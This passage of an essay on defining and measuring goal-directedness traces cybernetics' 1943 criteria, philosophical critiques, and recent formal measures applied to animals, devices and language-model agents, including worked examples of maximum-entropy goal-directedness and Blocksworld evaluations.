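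The mouse also needs a chance to learn about the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the grid many times. The mouse can adapt if the experimenter moves the cheese for a whole series of trials, but it has no way to know if the cheese is moved in a single trial after it has finished learning. The paper's diagrams therefore distinguish two kinds of variable. Some, such as the mouse's choice and its final position, describe a single trial. Others, called mechanism variables, describe how the trials work. These include the chance of slipping, the usual place of the cheese and the mouse's decision rule. An agent's decision rule depends on the mechanisms that determine what follows from its actions.

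In such a diagram, an arrow runs from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule, although the mouse finds the cheese only after choosing. Kenton and colleagues point out that this fits a description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past through a model of the future. Their sources for this description include a 1951 publication by von Foerster, who edited the Macy proceedings, and his colleagues. The mouse learned from earlier trials where the cheese tends to be, so the arrow does not bring back final causes. Rosenblueth and colleagues had similarly explained the torpedo's behavior without a backward cause, by pointing to a signal from the ship's present position.

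Under the 1943 definition, an observer tests a torpedo by moving the ship and watching whether the torpedo turns. Under Kenton's definition, the observer changes the effect of turning the rudder and watches whether the torpedo learns to steer differently. Kenton's definition is close to Perry's requirement that a response occur only if it leads to the result, and it is why Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent apart from the process that created it.

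Other recent definitions are harder to apply. Flint defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations. Kenton and colleagues object that this does not specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. The 1943 paper left a similar question open about the gun and its pointer.

### Goal-directedness by degrees

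*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, takes a different approach. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's method depends on which variables the investigator labels as mechanisms. An investigator can draw essentially the same mouse with or without these labels, and the method finds an agent only in the labelled drawing. The method also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas Dennett's standard allows for degrees, since attributing a goal can be more or less useful.

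MacDermott and colleagues consider a system's decisions goal-directed to the extent that an observer can predict them well by assuming the system is optimising some utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better outcomes. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To calculate it, the observer needs to know what a system with a given goal would do, without assuming that it is perfect at pursuing the goal. MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success. For each level they take the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. When there is a single choice, the predicted probability of an action *a* with utility *U*(*a*) is

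*P*(*a*) = *e*^(*βU*(*a*)) / (sum of *e*^(*βU*(*b*)) over all available actions *b*)

The number *β* stands for how reliably the system pursues the goal. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *β* grows it chooses the best action more and more often. The observer picks the *β* that predicts the actual behaviour best and compares the result with a random guess among the *n* available actions:

MEG = maximum over *β* of the average of [ln *P*(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)]

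If the system makes several decisions, the observer adds up the terms for each of them.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. Let getting the cheese have utility 1 and missing it −1. The best *β* is ln 2, which makes the predicted probability of going toward the cheese 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Then

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

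A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes toward it 80 per cent of the time, but with a negative *β*. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this can make such scores negative. Rosenblueth and Wiener might have kept the score positive, since they thought a machine could have the goal of avoiding light as well as seeking it.

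The score does not change if the observer doubles every utility, and it is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. It is higher when there are more decisions. Ten choices like the 80-per-cent mouse's would give 1.9, because a longer run of such choices is less likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one.

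They tested this in a simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and calculated MEG for the best policy each time. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Except for the small rise from three squares to four, the score fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed.

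An observer who does not know the goal can choose a variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and look for the utility function over it that best predicts the behaviour. In the cliff world, the score for the best function stayed between 32 and 36 for all four goal sizes. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares even when others would also have counted.

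A system's score depends heavily on which variable the observer chooses. If the observer chooses the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because we can always say that the system's goal was to do exactly what it did. By that standard, Rózsahegyi's broken clock had the goal of stopping at eleven. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) is toward the text it produces. A system may also score low because the observer did not think to measure what it was pursuing.

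To calculate MEG, the observer must also be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so recordings of the system's past behaviour are not enough. The score describes behaviour in one set of conditions, and the goal it identifies may just happen to fit the behaviour in those conditions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's could help by showing which goals still predict the behaviour after conditions change.

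MEG has nothing equivalent to the error signal in the 1943 paper. It gives the mouse a score for a single choice that the mouse cannot correct, and it could also score a snake's strike at a frog, which the snake cannot correct either.

### Ability and effort

A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time may have a weak appetite or a poor sense of smell, and MEG does not distinguish between them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If *R* is the average return an agent actually achieves, *R*₀ the return from acting at random, and *R*_c the return it would achieve by making full use of its capabilities, then

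goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀)

An agent that uses everything it has scores 1, however limited its abilities, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks in Blocksworld, a text-based environment where a model can measure, pick up and stack blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower 15 centimetres high on average, and the best two make one of 17. If a model measures imperfectly and could reach 16.5 but averages 16.2, its goal-directedness score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.5 − 15) = 0.8. A model that could measure perfectly and also averaged 16.2 would score only (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6, because it used less of its ability.

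There were four main tasks:

- **Information Gathering**: build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, but the model can measure as often as it likes.
- **Cognitive Effort**: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- **Plan and Execute**: do the same and then build the towers. One action in five goes wrong at random, and one status message in five contains a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
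- **Combined**: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To measure a model's capabilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the blocks that seemed tallest. They used the simulated builder's average result as their estimate of *R*_c.

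The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short only on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the margins were too small to be certain. Both scored very high on Plan and Execute, even though no model did that task perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores were lower.

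All eight models, which are now old, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Yet it was able to measure carefully. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, it took ten measurements, including four on each of the two tallest blocks, and built the best possible tower.

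Everitt and colleagues checked whether the models did worse just because the conversations were longer. When they led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation, the models usually did better than on the whole task, so length did not fully explain the gap. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but did not close the gap.

This separation of effort from ability suits the failures that interested the cyberneticians. The patient whose hand shakes so badly that he spills his water could score 1 if he made full use of the control he had left.

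The experimenter supplies the goal, and the score doesn't measure any other goals the system may have. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be pursuing the assigned goal weakly or pursuing promptness strongly.

### What a score is about

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They say that the proposed measures show only how well a formal model fits a given system. Their argument draws partly on Dennett's intentional stance, under which several interpretations of the same behaviour can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A researcher who justifies a measure by appealing to Dennett therefore cannot also claim that it reveals an underlying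 property of the system.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point about prediction and adds that the problem is worse for language models than for animals. We can usually guess that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, but we have no such list of likely goals for a language model, so we are unsure of its goals as well as its beliefs.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples are less convincing. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every strategy is equally good, and conclude that MacDermott's definition makes the mouse goal-directed toward cheese whatever it does. But the formula gives this mouse a score of zero, because it cannot affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly reply that no behaviour could score higher in that grid, but a score of zero still means there is no evidence of a goal.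 They also imagine a stone that craves cheese, but admit that MacDermott's rule about outcomes a system cannot affect may already handle it, and that Everitt's method could in theory handle such cases too, by accounting for the system's capabilities.

An example with two mice raises a more serious problem. Each mouse can smell the cheese and respond to what the other does. If they are competing and one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a mistake. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, so the dependence is circular, which MacDermott's causal diagrams do not allow. Methods from game theory can handle it, but they require further assumptions about the mice, and the amount of calculation grows very quickly with the number of possible decisions. Wiener avoided a similar difficulty when he gave up on predicting pilots who were deliberately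 evading fire.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how an observer could tell the goal of eating cheese from a more specific goal, such as eating this piece, or a more general one, such as staving off hunger. In all these cases, the researcher has to decide what to include in the model before calculating anything.

This makes a score relative to a model, but not arbitrary. Two researchers who choose the same mouse, variable and utility function will get the same number, and a mouse that ignores the cheese will score lower than one that chases it. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where appropriate. Researchers still disagree about whether there is a further fact about what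 the mouse wants, and Rosenblueth and colleagues faced the same question when they wrote "may be interpreted".

### Behaviour alone, or internal states too

Some recent writers on law and governance define goal-directedness by behaviour alone. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, calls AI agents goal-oriented because they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. It uses words like "want" in "a purely behaviorist sense", which is enough to predict what an agent will do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari developed from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. Part of the test grades how stable a system's goals are. The lowest grade is for purely reactive behaviour, the second for a system that can restate a goal but is easily diverted from it, and the third for one that keeps a goal within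 a single context.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would identify its goals. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse looks for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They tested only one method on one pair of artificial tasks, and they acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used may explain the failure.

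Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism of behavioural measures as a reason to study internal states alongside behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It always chose the best available move on open grids, but did so only 67 per cent of the time on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

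The model was less reliable when the grid contained something that looked like a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal square. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model may have learned from games that keys are worth having.

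To find out how the model represented the grid, they then trained a small network, called a probe, to identify what was in each cell from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and on average it placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the map reconstructed by the probe had been accurate.

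Taylor would have recognised this as an explanation by belief and desire. A man may walk the wrong way to the station because he is mistaken about where it is, even though he wants to get there as much as anyone. An observer who compared his route only with the station's actual location would underestimate how goal-directed he was.

The evidence that the model uses this map to choose its moves is weaker. Overall, its moves agreed slightly better with the real grid than with the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe having to give a single position for the model and for the goal when the internal representation is imprecise. When they allowed several candidate positions, agreement with the reconstructed grid rose above agreement with the real one, but more candidates also give a move more ways to count as correct. They also altered the model's internal activity,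 using activity from grids in which the model or the goal was in a different place. Altering a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map did not change the model's choices. Its choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. They regard the causal link between the map and the behaviour as an open problem.

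## Does the source of energy matter?

Under the 1943 classification, an observer first checks whether an object powers its own behaviour and, only if so, asks whether it has a goal. None of the measures that researchers have built for artificial agents takes energy into account.

### What the division keeps out

Rosenblueth and colleagues say only that energy "affords a basis for classification". They never say why they divide active from passive behaviour, but the likeliest reason is to keep thrown stones from counting as purposeful. A thrown stone reaches a definite correlation with the ground when it lands, and their definition of purpose requires only that behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to such a final condition. Because they class the stone as passive, they can exclude it without deciding whether its motion was directed to the ground.

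They don't mention falling bodies, but the same reasoning would exclude them. Greek physics had given falling bodies an end. As McCulloch and Pitts recall in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the Greeks thought that everything has a natural place to go. For a lifeless thing that place lies outside it, whereas a living thing has its end within it. Anyone who hoped to make purpose respectable in 1943 had good reason not to attribute it to falling stones.

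The energy accounts of a ball and a torpedo look very different. A ball of 0.15 kilograms thrown at 20 metres per second carries

½ × 0.15 × 20² = 30 joules

and all of it came from the thrower's hand. Now suppose that a homing torpedo's motor draws 4 kilowatts for ten minutes, or 2.4 million joules, from its battery. Suppose also that the ship's noise reaches the torpedo's microphones at a pressure of one pascal. In seawater, such a sound carries about 0.65 millionths of a watt per square metre, so microphones with a total area of 100 square centimetres receive about 4 millionths of a joule in the ten minutes. The battery supplies roughly 600 billion times as much energy as the signal.

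The ball is harder to classify than it seems. By the 1943 definition, an active object may store energy from an earlier input. A ball thrown across a garden might carry 30 joules from the hand to a window, and the hand is no longer acting on it when it hits. If kinetic energy counts as stored energy, the ball is the source of the energy that breaks the glass. Rosenblueth and colleagues give "the throwing of an object" as their example of passive behavior, which suggests that they were thinking of the launch and not the impact. They don't say which kinds of storage count.

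### The compass needle

Taylor raised the case of a magnetic compass in his 1950 criticism. If someone pushes the needle away from north and lets go, it swings back and settles. It has no battery. The earth's field turns it with a torque of

*mB* sin *θ*

where *m* is the strength of the needle's magnetism, *B* the strength of the horizontal field and *θ* the needle's angle from north. The push put a little energy into the needle and the field together, and the needle gets it back as it swings.

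In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the needle's behaviour as passive. But they also wrote that "it appears to be desirable to regard" the needle's return as purposeful, with its resting position as the goal. Von Glasersfeld quotes this passage in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*.

That concession contradicts the 1943 classification, in which only active behaviour can be purposeful. If the needle's resting position can be its goal, it is hard to see why the ground can't be the stone's goal, or the bottom of a bowl a marble's. Rosenblueth and Wiener would need some other reason to exclude these cases, because they can no longer rely on the distinction between active and passive behaviour.

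Von Glasersfeld rejects the example. He argues that the external field determines where the needle comes to rest as completely as the wind determines which way a weathervane points, or a horse determines which way its cart goes. A feedback mechanism instead responds to the relation between a signal and a reference value inside the mechanism. He thinks classifying systems by their energy source is useful to engineers but doesn't help clarify purpose.

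He is right that the needle compares nothing, but the field alone doesn't determine which way it points. If the maker had magnetised the needle the other way round, the same field would turn its painted end to the south. The needle differs more clearly from the torpedo in that the field both guides and drives it. In a field a quarter as strong, the needle takes twice as long to complete a swing. If a ship makes a quarter of the noise, the torpedo's motor is no weaker, and the torpedo can turn as hard as before as long as its microphones can still pick up the sound.

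An object with its own energy supply can respond strongly to a weak signal, and in whatever direction its circuits determine. This may be the best argument for caring about where the energy comes from, and Perry's requirement of a reserve of energy is consistent with it.

### The soaring bird and the windmill

A soaring bird shows what the criterion costs. Suppose a gull weighs 1 kilogram and sinks at 0.7 metres per second when it glides through still air. It loses

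1 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 7 joules

of energy every second. If it finds air that rises at 0.7 metres per second, it stays level, and the air supplies those 7 watts. To remain in the rising air, the gull has to keep correcting its course. When it drifts toward the edge and the lift weakens, it banks back toward the middle.

A soaring bird steers by negative feedback, but the 1943 paper gives soaring flight as an example of passive behaviour, because the bird controls energy that stays outside it. Since only active behaviour can be purposeful in the paper's sense, a soaring bird has no purpose, however well it steers. Rosenblueth and colleagues don't point this out.

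A defender could answer that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" applies the labels "active" and "passive" to "a given specific reaction". The gull's muscles tilt its wings with energy from its last meal, so the tilting is active even if the climb is passive. The tilting could then count as purposeful. But the gull tilts its wings to stay up, and the air supplies the energy for that, so an observer still could not call the whole performance purposeful.

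Sailors, including the steersman after whom cybernetics is named, are in the same position as the gull. The wind supplies nearly all the energy of a voyage under sail. By the 1943 wording, the ship and its crew, taken as one object, therefore behave passively even when they reach the port they set out for.

Unlike the gull and the sailors, a windmill's fantail has no energy of its own to steer with. *The Engineering of Purpose* lists it among early devices that used feedback control, and dates its use in England and Scotland to the eighteenth century. The fantail is a small wheel at right angles to the main sails. While the sails face the wind, the fantail is edge-on to it and stays still. When the wind shifts, it strikes the fantail from the side and spins it, and gears turn the top of the mill until the fantail is edge-on again.

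The wind provides both the signal and the power for a windmill's fantail, so even the better argument for the energy criterion doesn't cover this case. The fantail corrects an error and stops when the error is gone. A weathervane also turns into the wind and is powered by it. If only one of the two works by feedback, the source of the energy can't be what distinguishes them.

### Where the object ends

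Whether behaviour counts as active also depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the object. The 1943 paper doesn't mention thermostats, but its wording gives different verdicts on the same heating system:

| What the observer treats as the object | Where the energy for the heat comes from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat alone | A furnace outside the object | Passive |
| The thermostat and a gas furnace | A gas main outside the object | Passive |
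| The thermostat, an oil furnace and its full tank | The tank | Active |

Suppose two neighbours have the same thermostat at the same setting, but one house burns gas from the main and the other burns oil from a tank in the cellar. Both houses would stay equally warm, but only the second would be heating itself actively, because its fuel is stored inside. If deliveries stopped, the gas house would start to cool at once, while the other would stay warm until the tank ran dry. A householder may care about that, but it doesn't affect the temperature either system is set to hold.

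Older devices raise the same difficulty. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes the float valve in a toilet tank, which opens when the water falls and closes when it rises again. Pressure in the pipe fills the tank. Neither Watt's governor nor the engine supplies the steam that the governor regulates. The system is active only if the observer counts the boiler and its coal as part of it.

Even a falling stone, which the division seemed to exclude, can count as active, depending on what the observer takes as the object. The energy of a raised stone belongs to the stone and the earth together. If the observer takes only the stone as the object, gravity acts on it from outside. If the observer takes the stone and the earth as one object, that object stored energy from whoever lifted the stone, and it supplies all the energy of the fall.

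Rosenblueth and colleagues could say that they never claimed there was a natural boundary and let the investigator choose the object. McCulloch and Pitts faced a similar choice with their appetitive devices, whose circuits run outside the system. A classification that depends on the boundary may still be informative, since a gun follows a moving target only with its pointer.

An oil tank added to a thermostat doesn't sense the temperature or respond to it, and the two together correct the same errors the thermostat corrected alone. If the thermostat can have a purpose under the 1943 definition only once the tank is added, the definition ties purpose to the wrong feature.

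### Information, energy and the growth of swings

McCulloch and Pitts went to the other extreme and treated energy as irrelevant, because what went round the circuit was information. They described a feedback circuit by its loop gain and its natural period, the time a signal takes to go round. An engineer can measure both without knowing where the energy comes from. On this view, the gas house and the oil house contain the same feedback device.

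Their picture of a nerve cell shows why they could leave energy out. They compare the cell to a telegraphic repeater, which receives a signal and then sends one of its own. A repeater has its own power, so the message leaves at full strength however faint it was on arrival. Energy drops out of the calculation because every cell has enough of it. McCulloch and Pitts did not suppose that a circuit could run on information alone. In the same paper they write that the future does not alter the present, and that "only the ergs within it, the energies, do that". (An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.)

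Energy does affect how a circuit can fail. Control theory, the engineering study of feedback, has its own definition of a passive system, which is easy to confuse with the 1943 one. Let *u*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) be a system's input and output, chosen so that their product is the power flowing in. They might be a force and a velocity, or a voltage and a current. Let *S* be the energy stored in the system, which is never negative. The system is passive if, for every input and every time *T*,

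*S*(*T*) − *S*(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ *u*(*t*) *y*(*t*) d*t*

A passive system cannot give out more energy than it has taken in, plus whatever it held at the start. Springs, weights and electrical resistors are all passive. A telephone amplifier is active if the engineer counts only its signals and not its power supply, because its output signal carries more energy than its input signal.

The two definitions treat stored energy in opposite ways. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, an object that draws on its own store behaves actively. In control theory, a passive system can have a store, as long as it can't deliver more than the store contains. A clock running on a wound spring is therefore active in the 1943 sense but passive in the engineer's. A torpedo is also passive in the engineer's sense if *S* includes the charge in its battery, but active if the engineer treats the battery as a steady supply outside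 the model. The 1943 term also describes a single reaction, whereas the engineer's describes what a system could do under any input.

The engineer's definition is useful because it limits what feedback can do. Connect two passive systems in a loop so that each receives the other's output, with the sign reversed on one side to make the feedback negative. Then *u*₁ = −*y*₂ and *u*₂ = *y*₁, and the total power flowing into the pair is

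*u*₁*y*₁ + *u*₂*y*₂ = −*y*₂*y*₁ + *y*₁*y*₂ = 0

The energy stored in the loop cannot grow, so its swings cannot keep growing. A compass needle, for example, overshoots north several times, but friction makes each swing smaller than the last.

The patient with purpose tremor is different because his muscles supply energy. When a correction arrives late, the two terms above no longer cancel, and a powered system can add energy to a swing that it should be damping. A ship's steering engine can oscillate until it breaks because steam powers it. An engineer who wants to know whether a device could shake itself to pieces therefore has to consider its energy supply, although the energy supply doesn't show what the device's goal is.

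### Whether the system can affect the outcome

The recent measures of goal-directedness use a different condition. MacDermott and colleagues include no term for energy, but they prove that a system is never goal-directed toward a utility function it cannot affect. If nothing the system does changes the expected utility, every policy achieves the same expected utility. The prediction based on the goal is the most random of these policies, which chooses each of the *n* available actions with probability 1/*n*. This is identical to the random guess used as the baseline, so the score is zero.

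Rajcic and Søgaard test this by replacing the mouse in the grid with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so it could do no better at reaching the cheese, and its random behaviour is indistinguishable from its best. If the only test were whether it does as well as possible, the stone would count as a perfect seeker of cheese, but the result about outcomes excludes it.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Here they think the answer depends on how the observer sets up the model. MacDermott and colleagues state their result in terms of arrows in a causal diagram, and an observer could reasonably draw an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to the utility. The result would then not apply. But the score would still be zero, because both moves lead to the same utility *U*,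 and the predicted probability of each is

*e*^(*βU*) / (*e*^(*βU*) + *e*^(*βU*)) = ½

whatever the value of *β*. The observer could get a higher score only by choosing a utility function that prefers one way of falling in to another.

This condition handles the cases where the energy criterion failed. The gull's banking affects whether it stays in the air, even though the air lifts it. A thermostat's switching affects the temperature of the room. If the thermostat has two options at each decision and always chooses the one that serves its setting, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69, per decision, whether the furnace burns gas or oil.

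A falling stone is a harder case than one lying still. Suppose an observer puts a falling stone in a grid, treats its direction at each step as a choice among up, down, left and right, and assigns higher utility to ending up lower. The stone goes down every time. Its movements affect where it ends up, and it scores ln 4, or about 1.39, per step, the highest score possible with four options. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) would have excluded this stone at once, at least if the earth doesn't count as part of it.

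MacDermott and colleagues let the observer decide which variables might be decisions, and few observers would include the direction a stone falls. Dennett gives a better reason for leaving it out than the claim that the stone affects nothing, which can't be the reason. He argues that a goal adds nothing to what the laws of motion already predict. An observer who accepts Dennett's reason can exclude the stone and still say that the gull has a goal, if the goal of staying in the rising air predicts its turns better than any simple rule does.

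## Can a goal be read from observed behaviour?

A gull circling in rising air may be trying to stay in the lift, over the cliff that turns the wind upward, or close to the other gulls. On most afternoons, all three goals would lead to the same turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition requires an observer to choose one final state before measuring error, but it gives no procedure for choosing it.

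### Every process ends somewhere

Seeing where behaviour leads may not be enough to identify its goal. The British psychologist C. A. Mace had argued in 1935 that we can plausibly call any resulting state of affairs the goal of the process. Taylor, who cites him, also thought it hard to single out the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in a human purpose.

Suppose a torpedo follows a ship through three turns, runs out of battery and washes up on a beach. If we judge by the result, its goal was the beach. Nobody would believe this, but perhaps only because we know what navies use torpedoes for. The beach did not guide the torpedo, just as rest does not guide Perry's moving body as it slows to a stop.

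A single run is not enough to identify a goal, and many philosophers after 1943 looked for a pattern across several runs. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes the two features they relied on. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system compensates when something would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon placed anywhere in a field flies toward the nearest prey, and it adjusts its flight when the prey moves. The torpedo reached the beach only once, and by drifting, so its behaviour showed neither feature.

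### A cat at a mousehole

This works for systems that often succeed. Scheffler discussed the subject in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958), and in a 1963 book he described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole with no mouse in it. No mouse is there to send the cat a signal, just as there was no stone to guide Taylor's alchemist. The crouching also fits several goals, since an observer can't tell whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or a bird.

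An obvious repair is to ask what the cat would have done, but the answer seems to support cream as the cat's goal just as much as a mouse. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, and Scheffler points out that it would also have gone for a bowl of cream if someone had put one within reach.

An observer could test whether a cat crouching at a hole is waiting for a mouse or hoping for cream, because a liking for cream doesn't explain why the cat is crouching there. If the observer blocked the hole and moved the smell of mouse to another one across the room, a cat waiting for a mouse should move to the new hole, while a cat hoping for cream would have no reason to. Bennett's *Cognitive ethology* treats this kind of dependable switching between means as the evidence for a goal. If an animal's goal is to eat, it will kill when killing would soon get it food, and climb when climbing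 would.

Tugby doubts that goal-directedness can be defined by what a system would do. Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon, which it much prefers, as soon as one appeared. Then it isn't true that the cat would catch the mouse, although it is waiting for one. We could say instead that the cat would catch the mouse unless something interfered. But if "interfered" covers anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the same statement is true of everything, including things without goals, such as chairs. Tugby suggests taking seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, and that it explains what they would do rather than consisting in it.

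Inferring a goal from behaviour is easier than defining what a goal is. A doctor can diagnose an infection from a fever even though some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. Similarly, a cat that has followed the smell of mice to twenty different holes is very probably after mice, regardless of how it would have responded to salmon.

### The same goal in more or less detail

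Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. More observations of the same kind will not answer this question. In one of their examples, a tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it in less than a certain time. If she wins every match in under two hours, her record fits both the goal of winning and the goal of winning in under two hours.

To tell whether a player wants to win or to win quickly, an observer needs a match in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour. After two hours, a player who wanted only to win should try as hard as before, but one who wanted a quick win has already failed and may try less hard. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, or go for cheese in a different grid. An experimenter could test both. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that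 such questions never end, but each answer rules out some possible goals, and an experimenter who only wants to know whether cheddar works as bait doesn't need to answer them all.

Sometimes no experiment can separate two possible goals, because one cannot be reached without the other. Rajcic and Søgaard mention an astronaut who thinks she is on her way to the Evening Star until an astronomer tells her that she is going to Venus. The Evening Star is Venus, so no experiment could move one without the other. Taylor's account by belief and desire could still distinguish the two goals, since she may want to reach the Evening Star and have no wish to visit Venus, but an observer could not tell them apart from her flight path.

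### Disturb it and see

*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes a method for finding what a system is controlling. William T. Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, had worked since the 1950s on a feedback theory of behaviour, now called perceptual control theory. It holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive at internally set values.

In the test for the controlled quantity, an observer guesses which quantity the system is controlling and works out how far a disturbance should move it if the system did nothing. If the quantity moves that far, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves because the system's actions cancel the disturbance, the guess may be right. The observer must also check that the system senses the quantity, since it can't control what it doesn't sense.

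Cziko's example in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a later chapter of *The Things We Do*, is a cruise control that holds a car at 65 miles per hour. It can't sense a hill, a headwind, a trailer or a leaking tyre, but it compensates for them because each affects the speed. An observer could predict from this how long a journey will take, but not how much fuel it will use, because the fuel has to vary for the speed to stay the same. In the test, a hill barely changes the speed but changes the fuel flow a great deal, so the speed is the better guess at the goal.

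The test also answers Mace. If someone drags the stranded torpedo ten metres along the beach, it stays there. When someone pushed it off course while its motor was running, it turned back toward the ship. A marble in a bowl also returns when someone flicks it, but the slope of the bowl accounts for that, so an observer who has included the slope in the calculation has no further resistance to explain.

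### The heater and the lamp

Suppose a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees on a winter day. It may be controlling the temperature of the room's air or only that of its own sensor. Opening a window doesn't show which, because the air and the sensor both cool, the heater works harder, and both return to 20.

A lamp placed beside the sensor would by itself warm the sensor by 3 degrees and have almost no effect on the rest of the room.

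| What the observer does | If the heater controls its sensor | If the heater controls the air |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sensor 20, air 20 | Sensor 20, air 20 |
| Opens a window | Sensor 20, air 20 | Sensor 20, air 20 |
| Puts a lamp beside the sensor | Sensor 20, air 17 | Sensor 23, air 20 |

Suppose an observer puts a lamp beside a heater's sensor, so that the sensor reads 3 degrees too high. A heater that controls its sensor reading will cut its output until the sensor is back at 20 degrees, which leaves the room at 17. An ordinary heater with one sensor will do this, and it needs other sources of information to do better. If it has five sensors around the room and uses the middle reading, one lamp makes almost no difference, because the other four sensors still agree. But if the observer puts lamps beside three of them, the middle reading is 3 degrees too high and the air again falls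 to 17. This heater therefore controls the middle reading, and it controls the air temperature only as long as most of its sensors measure it correctly.

The goal an observer infers also depends on what the observer counts as the system. A householder who feels cold at 17 degrees may turn the dial up to 23, which brings the air back to 20. An observer who treats the heater and the householder as one system would find that it regulates the air temperature, although the heater alone regulates only the sensor's temperature.

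### One handle and four bars of light

Powers tested people with a computer display and a control stick. The subject held the handle of a stick that pivoted near the elbow, and watched a short bar of light, the cursor, that could move up and down. Sixty times a second, the computer added the handle's position to a slowly changing random number and put the cursor at the sum. If *h* is the handle's position, *d* the random disturbance and *c* the cursor's position, then

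*c* = *h* + *d*

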